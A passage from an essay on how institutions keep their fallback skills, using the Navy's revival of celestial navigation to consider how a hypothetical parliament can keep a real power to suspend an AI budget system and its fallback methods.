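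Rehearsal preserves an institution's know-how and fallback methods, just as drills and refresher training preserve individual skills. The United States Navy stopped teaching officers to find their position from the sun and stars because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It later grew concerned that an enemy could jam or fake the satellite signals, so it resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy began teaching it again in 2015.

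The Navy could revive celestial navigation with little effort because others had preserved the skill. International rules require officers on merchant ships to learn it, so the Navy could still find teachers and textbooks. The academy's course lasted only a few hours, so its graduates were far from expert, but they would know what the method was and where to start. If every navy and shipping company had dropped the subject for two generations, reviving it would have been more like the reinvention MacKenzie and Spinardi describe.

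### The hypothetical parliament's power of suspension

By Albert's tests, parliament's power to suspend an AI system has not lapsed through disuse (desuetude). Twenty years of disuse may be long enough, but members have not consciously avoided using the power, and nobody has repudiated it. The power could lapse if party leaders began promising at each election never to suspend the budget system, perhaps to reassure lenders. A formal vote reaffirming the power would take only a day, but it would not alone help the ministry draw up a budget.

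The ministry's old files contain the formula for dividing money between schools, but they may not record what experienced officials knew about using it, such as which head teachers routinely overestimated their pupil numbers. Officials who remember this will keep retiring whatever parliament does, so passing on their knowledge is more urgent than holding a vote.

The fallback may be in worse condition. The old method relied on an accountant in each district, paper returns from schools and a way for the ministry to pay teachers directly. If the district accountants have gone, officials could draw up a good budget and have no way to deliver the money. The government could keep a basic payment method ready, but it would have to do so deliberately, whereas Hydro's plant just happened to keep its old computers.

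Dependence is the hardest of the four to reverse, because it grows outside parliament and the ministry. The credit system may use the budget system's forecasts to decide where to lend, and the electricity system may use them to predict demand. Suspending one system would then disrupt the other two. Parliament could limit this by requiring each system to be able to run on figures from another source. This rule would be much easier to impose before the systems were connected than afterwards.

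Parliament could also make the budget system's authority expire every five years unless members voted to renew it. Parliament's inaction would then end the system's authority instead of weakening its own. But members could renew it without examining how the system worked. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and Congress has let them. A renewal vote would mean more if it had to follow a trial suspension in one district.
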